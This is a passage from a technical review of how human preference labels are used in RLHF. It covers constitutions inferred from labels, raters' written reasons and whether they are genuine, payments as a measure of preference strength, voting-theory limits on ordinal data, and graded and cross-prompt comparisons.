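4. Ask a language model which answer each principle favours in each pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant. Compare these votes with the raters' labels.
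5. Discard principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keep the top few.

A language model then uses the finished constitution to relabel the pairs. The share of new labels that match the originals measures how well the constitution fits.

The method does extract information from labels. Findeis and colleagues tested it on datasets built from arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream, and the constitutions it produced often closely matched these rules. They also reversed 648 human judgements from the AlpacaEval dataset, so that a language model's default preferences would predict the labels poorly. On pairs not used to write the constitution, GPT-4o reproduced 34% of the reversed labels without it and 61% with it.

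However, the first step is still a guess. A language model given the glooben pair has the same evidence as anyone else who sees only the label. The fourth step removes guesses that fail on other pairs, but it will keep the guess that raters prefer detail if they usually choose the more detailed answer, whatever their reason. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well, and that they can't show raters used any of the principles.

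In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found that different ways of discovering principles produced constitutions that reproduced the labels about equally well but differed substantially in content. *Democratic ICAI*, a 2026 variant of ICAI, collects several competing explanations for each choice by staging a debate between personas. This widens the range of guesses, but one still can't tell from the label which of them the rater had in mind.

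A second gap appears when principles conflict, because a list of principles doesn't specify how to weigh them. Take three principles for the painkiller question: answer directly, avoid medical risk, and be brief. The first favours answer A, and the other two favour the referral in answer B. A majority vote among the principles picks B, but a rule that puts directness first picks A.

Clifford and colleagues measured this gap across three datasets and six language models. Given the same principles, a language model judge and a simple majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs. The judge reproduced 64.5% of the raters' labels on new pairs, and the majority vote 60.7%. The answers also depended on which model interpreted the principles. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they picked the same answer about 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% for one model asked twice.

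Discarding weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised the majority vote's accuracy to 64.6%, close to the judge's 65.5%. Clifford and colleagues suspect that a judge given a poor list uses its own preferences where the list falls short. If so, some of the judge's accuracy comes from those preferences and is not evidence about the raters.

### Starting from written reasons

Bell and colleagues call their alternative Grounded Constitutional AI. It gives a language model the rater's written reason for choosing an answer, which the model rephrases as a general principle. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the model has to guess the reason.

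The method also draws on PRISM, a survey in which people, before talking to any of the models in the study, described the principles an AI system should follow. Bell and colleagues added these statements because comparisons rarely reveal concerns about behaviour that models already avoid. One respondent asked for no "vile or unethical responses", a wish that a rater could not express by comparing two polite answers.

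| Step | Inverse Constitutional AI | Grounded, from raters' reasons | Grounded, from statements of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding principles | Guess them from each label | Rephrase each written reason | Split each statement into separate principles |
| Grouping them | Into a fixed number of groups | By a threshold of similarity | So that each sizeable body of opinion stays represented |
| Selecting them | Correct votes minus incorrect votes | Share of relevant labels predicted correctly, with a penalty for rare principles | How closely the principles in a group resemble one another |

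The grounded method also summarises the five most central principles in a group, instead of picking one at random. The constitution Bell and colleagues tested took five of its ten principles from each source.

Whether a rater's reason is kept still depends on the labels. The score for a principle is the number of labels it predicts correctly, divided by 9 plus the number of pairs to which it applies. A principle that applies to nine pairs and is right every time scores 9/18, or 0.50. One that applies to 100 pairs and is right 60 times scores 60/109, or 0.55. A sincere but uncommon reason can therefore score lower than a common one that is often wrong.

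### Whole constitutions and single principles

Bell and colleagues showed 51 people a constitution made by each method. Of these, 41 personally preferred the grounded one and 10 the inverse one. The split was 40 to 10, with one tie, when they were asked which should govern AI for the US population. The widest margin was on moral grounding, where the grounded constitution won by 43 to 2.

Another 50 people rated principles one at a time, without seeing the constitutions, and the advantage disappeared. On a five-point scale of personal agreement, the inverse principles averaged 4.57 and the grounded ones 4.43, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The inverse principles also had slightly higher averages on every other measure.

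Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. The two lists seem to support this. All ten inverse principles concern how to answer, such as being clear, detailed, polite and relevant. Hardly anyone would object to any of them, but they omit honesty, harm and bias, which the grounded list covers. Someone who reads a single principle can't tell what the list omits.

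It is much less clear that the raters' reasons produced the advantage, because the grounded method also used the PRISM statements. Across the two preference questions, 70 of the 102 written explanations mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 favoured the grounded constitution. These themes are far more common in the PRISM statements than in the HelpSteer2 reasons. Words about fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, and words about safety in 10.7% and 2.5%. The methods also differ in how they group and summarise principles, which could have affected the result.

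One detail suggests that the written reasons helped. Participants mentioned factual accuracy more than any other theme when they explained their choices. A quarter of the HelpSteer2 reasons contain words about accuracy, but the inverse method, which used only the labels, produced no principle about it. The grounded list has two such principles, though these could have come from PRISM, where accuracy is even more common.

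A fair test would use the same grouping and summarising to build four constitutions: one from labels alone, one from labels and reasons, one from labels and value statements, and one from all three. Another experiment has the same problem. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each of their two constitutions and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's responses and 37% of the other's. The difference is large, but the experiment doesn't show whether the reasons or the value statements caused it.

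### What many labels reveal without stated reasons

A developer who has only labels can still learn which features of answers are associated with being preferred. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this without choosing the features in advance. They turn both answers in a pair into numerical representations and subtract one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. They have a language model name each feature based on pairs in which that feature is strong, and they use a regression to estimate how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

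On Arena, refusing the request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. But raters in HH-RLHF preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. A developer who merges the two datasets is therefore training on contradictory preferences, which would be hard to see in the raw labels.

When used to predict labels across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so this figure applies to more subjective conversations.

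They also compared the features with explanations that raters had written for 5,000 choices, which their method had not used. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones. This suggests that the labels contain information about the reasons people give, though about 40% of explanations matched no active feature and some of the matches must be due to chance.

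In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, which gave 4,469 distinct preferences. They merged similar ones and dropped any category present in less than 1% of the data, leaving 21 categories that covered more than 89% of the preferences. Clarity appeared in 48% of choices, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

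Part of this coverage comes from how broad the categories are. Clarity alone accounts for 474 of the original preferences, and someone could call almost any winning answer clear. To check the explanations, Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people why someone else had preferred an answer. These people chose GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time. Outsiders therefore find the explanations plausible, but they could also find it plausible that the glooben rater wanted more detail.

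Analysis of this kind can find a preference only if the answers gave raters a chance to express it. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the paired answers differ, from those the raters express. They compare PRISM's conversations with a dataset called Community Alignment, where raters had the same instruction to discuss values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model asked to reflect diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as how much they emphasised the environment. Developers can check for such differences before they pay for any labels.

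### Training reward models on written reasons

The most direct use of a written reason is to improve the answer. *HelpSteer3 (2025)*, whose preference labels appear in NVIDIA's recipes, also contains written feedback from more than 7,000 people. Other people edited the answers based on that feedback. The developers used the results to train one model to write feedback and another to revise answers. They run both models when a user asks a question.

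Reasons can also improve the reward model. Some reward models write critiques as well as choosing between two responses. Developers usually train them by rewarding the right choice, but a model can make the right choice half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model.

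Their remedy adds a bonus for giving the same reasons as a person:

| Outcome of one judgement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong choice | 0 |
| Right choice, but the critique misses the human's main points | 1 |
| Right choice, and the critique matches the human's main points | 1 + λ |

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bonus. Another language model extracts the main points from both critiques and measures how much they overlap. Since most datasets have no human critiques, Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the bonus for pairs without them, and kept updating it as the reward model changed.

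With the same data and settings, the bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter reward model on all seven tests. The seven scores average 61.6% without the bonus and 63.4% with it, although the paper gives the second average as 64.8%. The effect was larger when each reward model was used to train a language model. Averaged over four AI judges, the language model trained with human critiques won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, with the rest tied. It also wrote shorter answers, so the judges were not simply rewarding length.

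Human critiques are expensive, so some developers generate reasons from the labels instead. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales (2024)* adds machine-written explanations to existing pairs, and reports that models trained on them need less data, make up fewer facts and are less biased towards long answers. *RationalRewards (2026)* applies a similar idea to image generation. A language model sees which image won and writes a reason, and the developers keep it only if it is enough to predict the choice. About 72% of the reasons passed.

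This filter removes explanations that are vague or contradict the label, but it can't identify the rater's actual reason. "Response 2 is more detailed" would pass for the glooben pair because it predicts the right winner. Machine-written reasons probably help because the language model has learned which differences tend to matter, much as we know that a student is unlikely to pick a university for its place in the alphabet. Wojtowicz and colleagues found direct evidence that such background knowledge helps. They had a language model list reasons for choosing each option, condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, and used only those dimensions to predict people's choices. Compared with using ten random dimensions, this raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on moral dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

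The machine-written explanations made the reward model more accurate even though nobody had asked the raters for their reasons. Better accuracy therefore doesn't prove that anyone has recovered those reasons.

### Whether a stated reason is the real one

Written reasons have a weakness too, because people may make them up after choosing. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they described nonexistent differences in quality, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

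In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the same weakness in people doing an RLHF rating task. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After four of each person's choices, Wu used the next page to show them the answer they had rejected, tell them they had selected it as the better one, and ask them to justify the choice. They did not object in 91% of the 200 cases.

One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title, the "morning star", to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications for swapped answers were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer could not have identified them by length or writing time.

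The experiment shows that people can fluently justify a choice they did not make, but not that their reasons for real choices are usually false. Some justifications described the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that the original reason survived the swap. The task also made mistakes easy. The justification page showed only one answer, and many choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. A rater with a strong view, like the one who chose answer A in the painkiller case, might be harder to fool.

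People may also repeat the reasons they were told to look for. *HelpSteer2-Preference (2024)* sorted raters' written reasons by the factors they mentioned. Qualities close to the rating guidelines, such as correctness and clarity, appeared in 90.1% of them, style in 5.9%, and agreement with the user's views in 1.4%. The developers took this as a sign that their guidance had kept raters focused on substance. But earlier research had found that style and flattery strongly influence such judgements, so the raters may have been swayed by style even when they gave reasons taken from the guidelines.

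One way to test a stated reason is to check whether it helps predict the same person's other choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a program displayed three inferences about a person's preferences after each choice, and the person affirmed or removed each one. This feedback raised the accuracy of predictions by 4.5 percentage points on moral dilemmas. It made no measurable difference on films, even though people clearly preferred the description of their taste that used their feedback. A person's agreement with a reason is therefore weak evidence that the reason guides their choices. Accuracy on films rose by 2.6 points when people could instead correct each inference on a five-level scale. However, the program suggested these reasons, and reasons that people write themselves might predict their choices better or worse.

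A more direct test is to change the feature that the rater named and leave everything else alone. For the glooben pair, a researcher could write two new versions of Response 1 and have raters compare each with the original Response 2:

| New version of Response 1 | If tone was the reason | If detail was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same length, but with a friendly request in place of the remark about language | Preference for Response 2 weakens or reverses | Preference stays the same |
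| Longer and more precise, but still dismissive | Preference stays the same | Preference for Response 2 weakens or reverses |

A single pair would prove little, because the rater might remember the original or choose inconsistently. Over several hundred pairs, the researcher could measure how often editing the named feature changed the choice, and compare that rate with the rate for features the rater hadn't mentioned. If the two rates were the same, the written reasons would be no better than guesses. Wu also suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. They then can't fit the criteria to their answer, although they may still ignore them.

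How much a rationalisation matters depends on the rater's role. If the label is evidence about what drives people's judgements, a false reason is bad evidence. If raters have authority to decide how a model should behave, a reason they are willing to defend may count even if it didn't cause their first choice, as it does in a moderated discussion. It is then more relevant to check whether they still accept the reason after seeing what else it would require. For example, someone who chose answer A because "the figure is on the packet anyway" could be asked whether the assistant should repeat anything printed on a packet, even to a user who sounds suicidal.

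## How much better one answer is

The painkiller rater thought answer A "much better" than answer B, but the label recorded only that A won. Labels like this are ordinal data because they record only which answer is better. Cardinal data also record by how much, in units that one can add and compare. Without such units, a corrected medical error and a corrected spelling mistake each count as one win.

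Not knowing how much better one answer is does little harm when the task is to pick the best answer to a single prompt. But every answer comes from the same network, so an update that improves some answers can make others worse. The developer then needs to know whether the improvement outweighs the damage.

### Two small wins against one large one

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous error in a medical recommendation. Model B does better on the other two prompts, but only in spelling and style.

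| Prompt | Better model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 |

Model B wins on two of the three prompts, yet model A is ahead by 99.6 overall. The Bradley-Terry loss also starts by counting every win equally, because each record adds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the two answers still have equal scores. Agreement between raters wouldn't distinguish large wins from small ones, since nearly everyone would agree on the better answer whether the other had a dangerous error or an obvious typo.

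Whitfill and Slocum tested whether training improves a model on some prompts by making it worse on others. They tracked 100 held-out examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start. Some of these increases may have come from mislabelled examples or chance failures to generalise, rather than from improvements on other examples. Even so, the labels didn't show which examples the developer would accept doing worse on.

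Strength also matters for a single decision when the outcome is uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the good result is worth 1, the mediocre one 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If the catastrophe is worth −5, the risky action averages 0.70 and is the better choice. If it is worth −50, the risky action averages −1.55 and the safe action is better. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

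### Why more labels do not help

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always pick the developer's most preferred model from those available if it receives only ordinal labels, no matter how many.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Their labels are identical, so an algorithm given those labels must return the same model to both, and one developer gets the wrong model.

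The theorem concerns how well an algorithm can serve one developer's preferences, so it doesn't depend on disagreement among raters. It does assume that those preferences are consistent enough for the value of a model to be a sum of the values of its answers. Under that assumption, Whitfill and Slocum also show that adding a constant to every score for one prompt never changes which model is best, and neither does multiplying all scores for all prompts by the same positive number. Multiplying the scores for only one prompt by a positive number can change which model is best. Ordinal labels stay the same under all three changes, so they can't rule out the last one.

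Ordinal labels are still enough to find the better model in some cases. If one model gives better answers to every prompt, it is the better model however much each prompt matters. A developer could also supply the missing weights without asking raters, for example by counting every comparison from a medical prompt fifty times. This is a simple and reasonable repair when raters are only extending the developer's own judgement, in Coyne's sense. But it gives the same weight to a comparison where the better answer corrects a dose and one where it only corrects a comma.

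### Asking what an improvement is worth

Economists often measure strength of preference by asking people how much they would pay for something. Whitfill and Slocum applied this to pairs of answers. Raters ranked the better answer first, then entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Unlike grades, dollar amounts can be compared as ratios, so a rater who enters $5 for one pair and $1 for another is treated as having a preference five times as strong for the first. The method assumes that an extra dollar has the same value to a rater however much they have already spent.

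Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They reported that choosing an answer and stating a payment took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. One high value, 6.34, was for a proper answer to a question about data structures instead of the spreadsheet error message "#NAME?". One low value, 0.13, was for a more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family".

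Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model with DPO on the choices and another with a cardinal version of DPO, which pushes the gap between two answers towards the stated payment. On held-out pairs, the second model's mean squared error in predicting payments was 55.92% lower.

That figure overstates what the payments added, because the second model's training minimised this kind of error. The two models' errors could differ widely even if payments were only noise, contrary to Whitfill and Slocum's argument that they would then be similar. Suppose the noise had a variance of 1. A model that always predicted the average payment would have an error of 1, while a model whose predictions had the right average but varied at random, also with a variance of 1, would have an error of 2. The first error is 50% lower, although neither model's predictions contain any information about strength. A fairer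 test would rescale DPO's gaps to fit the payments as closely as possible before comparing the errors, or check how well each model ranks the pairs by payment.

The payments themselves have limits too:

- They were hypothetical, so nobody had to spend anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. They also divide each rater's values by that rater's typical spread, so it wouldn't matter if someone doubled every figure. It would matter if people exaggerated more for safety than for style.
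- Only one rater judged each pair in the training data. On a small separate set, the raters' judgements matched about 67% of the time.
- Raters earned bonuses for matching one another, which rewards guessing what others would say.
- Some values came from a different question, in which raters compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1.

Rescaling also removes any real difference in how much raters care. Someone who thinks most improvements are trivial ends up with the same spread of values as someone who thinks they are vital. The amount a healthy rater would pay for a correct paracetamol dose may also be a poor guide to its value to a user with liver disease.

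### Whether payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model

Whitfill and Slocum also claim that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution of payments across the dataset. A logistic distribution is a symmetrical bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. The payments they collected were bunched more tightly in the middle and had thinner tails than the model implies, which they count as evidence against it.

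The logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model describes the noise in judgements of a single pair. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) states the model one comparison at a time, without assuming a distribution for the items' true qualities, so the true gaps can follow almost any distribution. If half the pairs in a dataset differed by a typo worth 0.2 and half by a medical error worth 100, the payments would form two clumps, and the model could still describe the choices within every pair. The claim would hold if every pair had the same true gap and payments varied only because of the model's noise.

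A proper test would have many raters judge the same pairs, then check whether the share who choose the better answer rises along a logistic curve as the average payment rises. The training data can't be used for this test because each pair has only one rater. The objection about typos and medical errors is stronger evidence against reading agreement as importance, and it doesn't depend on the shape of any distribution.

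### What training on payments changed

Whitfill and Slocum's most direct experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to decide which model they preferred overall. The same rater also made choices and stated payments for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum then used each training method to choose which model should get more weight in a blend of the two.

The payment method picked the rater's preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The rater was indifferent in 12 of these, so either choice counted as right. In the other 36, the payment method was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. This is good evidence that payments contain information about trade-offs, although a rater who has just priced three improvements may add up those prices when asked for an overall verdict.

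A second experiment replaced the raters with a reward model, which gave exact score gaps to the payment method and only the winner to DPO. The payment method reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This indicates what perfect measurements of preference strength could achieve, but people's stated payments are much noisier.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real payments:

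| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer, all pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two models got about the same share of pairs right, but the payment-trained model did better on pairs that mattered more. It lost 11 points on style, which is a desirable trade-off. But the effects are small, and both models were weak. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, which amounts to 2.1 percentage points. They report significance tests only for the three-prompt experiment. The benefit also varied with the strength of the penalty for differing from the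 starting model. With a weak penalty, the first row became 50% against 65%, and with a strong one, both models scored 34%.

### Queries as voters

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) reach a similar conclusion by treating training as an election. In their account, a pretrained model already has a fixed set of strategies for answering, such as replying directly or rechecking each step, and later training changes only which strategy it uses for which query. The strategies are the candidates, the queries are the voters, and each query's ballot is a ranking of the answers that the strategies would give to it.

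Their small example has three queries and three strategies, and a model that can't tell the queries apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. These values fit their example:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

With equal numbers of comparisons, RLHF again follows the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. It picks strategy A, although C is worth more in total. C never gives the best answer but always gives a good one. Another voting rule would not solve the problem, because if C's values were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, every ranking would stay the same but A would be the right choice.

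Zhao and colleagues suggest that rechecking is a real strategy of this kind, since it wastes time on questions the model would have got right anyway but catches errors on others. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, only one of which backtracked to check or revise its reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a rater, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The experiment shows how rechecking can lose comparisons, but it left out questions on which a direct answer would have been wrong and rechecking would have won.

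### A loss that grows with the number of strategies

Zhao and colleagues' general theorem covers any pretrained model and any training algorithm that learns only from comparisons. For each such pair, there is a set of values for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if the algorithm gets unlimited, noiseless comparisons and can ask for new ones as it learns.

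A simplified version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. It again assumes a model that can't distinguish between queries. Take 100 strategies and divide the queries into 10 equal groups. Strategy 1 gives the best answers in group 1, strategy 2 in group 2, and so on. The algorithm receives these rankings and sets how often to use each strategy. It must use at least one of the ten that are best in a group, say strategy 7, 10% of the time or less.

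Now suppose that group 7 is where the choice matters. Strategy 7 is worth 1 there and the other strategies almost nothing, while in the other nine groups every strategy is worth about 0.01. Tiny differences keep these values consistent with the rankings. The average values are then:

> Always using strategy 7: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109
>
> The algorithm's choice, at most: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

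The best model is almost six times better. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, it would be about 51 times better.

The result rests on three assumptions. First, training only redirects queries among existing strategies and doesn't create new ones. Zhao and colleagues cite growing evidence for this. Second, there are far more queries than strategies or internal categories for sorting queries, so the model can't send each query to its best strategy. If it could, rankings would be enough. Third, the value of an answer is a number that can be added up across queries.

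The square root describes a worst case. The values in the proof are chosen to be unfavourable once the algorithm's behaviour is known, so the square root doesn't estimate how much a typical developer loses. It does mean that no number of comparisons can guarantee a nearly optimal model.

The Bradley-Terry model uses noise in the labels to estimate how strong a preference is, but Zhao and colleagues argue that this requires knowing exactly how noise relates to strength. They consider a version in which the chance of preferring A to B is A's value divided by the sum of both values. An answer worth 2 then has a two-thirds chance of beating one worth 1, and so does an answer worth 200 against one worth 100. The labels again don't show which query matters more, and the guaranteed worst-case loss grows in direct proportion to the number of strategies.

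More encouragingly, in voting theory, a small amount of cardinal data can greatly reduce the loss. One voting method keeps the loss within a constant factor, using a number of numerical questions that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Raters might provide such data by flagging especially bad answers or stating the strength of a few selected preferences.

### The case for comparing instead of scoring

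Cardinal data are useful only if people can supply them accurately. Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 people either to compare items in pairs or to give each item a number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way.

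| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, converted scores | Median time, comparison | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
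| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

For relevance and taglines, which have no correct answer, "error" means disagreement between people. Direct comparison did better on every task and took less time.

Comparisons can't be converted into scores, and although scores can be converted into comparisons, the results can differ from the comparisons people make directly. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) supports this with a statistical test, which found that direct comparisons and converted ratings follow different distributions. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two model answers had the same helpfulness score out of five, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5%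 of cases.

A comparison carries less information than a score, so it can be the worse choice even when raters make fewer errors with it. Shah and colleagues show that comparisons give more accurate estimates when their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers. Questions of value have no known answers, but a developer could check which format better predicts raters' overall choice between two models, as in the three-prompt experiment.

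These findings are a strong argument against asking raters to score answers one at a time. They are a weaker argument against payments, because a rater who states a payment has already compared the two answers and is putting a price on the difference. If the price turns out to be unreliable, the developer can still use the rater's choice between the answers. Accurate comparisons alone also cannot settle trade-offs between prompts. Shah and colleagues' participants compared items on one common scale, such as area or age, whereas raters in ordinary RLHF never compare an answer to a medical question with an answer to a request for a poem.

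### Graded labels and margins

A graded label is a compromise between choosing the better answer and giving a number for how much better it is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither answer valid. The developers offered no option for a tie because they wanted raters to look for small differences.

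Raters found it hard to agree on both which answer was better and by how much. Their agreement was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The developers kept the three most similar grades for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart, and excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, but much of the rise came from discarding the grades that disagreed.

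Developers have used three simple ways to put grades into the Bradley-Terry loss. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, criticise all three for relying on numbers that someone has to choose by hand, without any model of how people assign grades. The painkiller question shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that 80 raters find answer A much better and 20 find answer B slightly better. With typical settings, the fitted score gaps are:

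| Method | Treatment of the grades | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Ignores them | 1.39 |
| Soft labels | Treats "much better" as a 95% chance of winning and "slightly better" as 75% | 1.45 |
| Scaled loss | Counts "much better" three times and "slightly better" once | 2.48 |
| Margin | Subtracts 3 or 1 from the winner's lead before computing the loss | 4.11 |

The scaled loss gives records with higher grades more influence when training can't fit every record. This would help in the medical example, provided that raters give the medical correction a higher grade. The loss doesn't set a larger target for a stronger preference, though. If all 100 raters had said "much better" about their favourite, the target would still be 1.39, because tripling the weight of every record leaves the balance between them unchanged.

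*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared three of these methods on the reward-model test RewardBench. Plain Bradley-Terry and the margin method both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. NVIDIA's developers kept the scaled loss for the later reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). The advantage almost disappeared when they applied the same three ideas to DPO. The trained language models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with margins of error of about three points.

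Afsharrad and colleagues replace the hand-picked numbers with thresholds that the model learns from the grades. The thresholds divide score gaps into ranges, with larger gaps corresponding to stronger grades, such as "better" rather than "slightly better". Random noise sometimes pushes a judgement into a neighbouring range. On 448 held-out pairs, their model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Reward models that were given thresholds only after ordinary training reached at best 16.1% and 48.7%.

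The gains in choosing the better answer were less consistent. The main version of the method beat all three hand-tuned ones in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that it made 35% fewer errors than plain Bradley-Terry, and that its errors were 87% smaller on average. Part of the reduction in error size may reflect smaller scores in general, because the method penalises large thresholds and so discourages large gaps between scores.

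Some developers avoid the cost of collecting grades by computing a margin automatically. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bases its margin on how much more likely the reward model itself would be to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. This improved the reward model for role-playing characters, but the margin measures the model's confidence rather than how strongly people preferred the chosen answer.

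Even an ideal system of grades doesn't fully determine how to trade off one prompt against another. A rater may grade both a corrected dose and a poem that now rhymes as "much better", judging each by the standards of its own prompt. The two-prompt proof then still applies, because two developers could assign the same grades and disagree about which prompt matters more. Learned thresholds don't help, because using them assumes that a grade stands for the same range of score gaps on every prompt.

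### Comparing across prompts

Raters can also compare answers to different prompts. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2025), raters saw two prompts, each with one answer, and decided which answer served its own prompt better. When both answers had beaten a rival answer to their own prompt, or both had lost to one, human and AI raters still had a clear preference in 71% of cases. For example, a person preferred a poor reply about a scratching dog to a refusal to suggest a chilli recipe, because the first at least tried to answer.

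Human raters agreed slightly less often than in ordinary comparisons, at 62% against 69% for summaries and 68.8% against 70.1% for helpful dialogue. Bansal and colleagues then trained a model on both kinds of comparison, using labels from ChatGPT. With ChatGPT also as the judge, the model beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue. It still beat DPO by 4.2 points on summaries when both used the same total number of labels, so the gain didn't come just from having more data.

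These comparisons help establish a common zero point, but adding a constant to one prompt's scores never changes which model is best. To settle a trade-off, a developer needs to compare the sizes of two improvements. Comparing answers can sometimes show indirectly which is larger. If the correct medical answer is better than the polished poem, and the dangerous medical answer is worse than the clumsy poem, then the medical improvement is larger. This works only if raters judge how good or bad each answer is overall. A rater who judges how well each answer fits its prompt might rate the correct dose and the polished poem equally. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that rankings don't measure strength of preference, and that some prompts are hard to compare, such as a request for a fried rice recipe and one for help stealing a neighbour's wifi.

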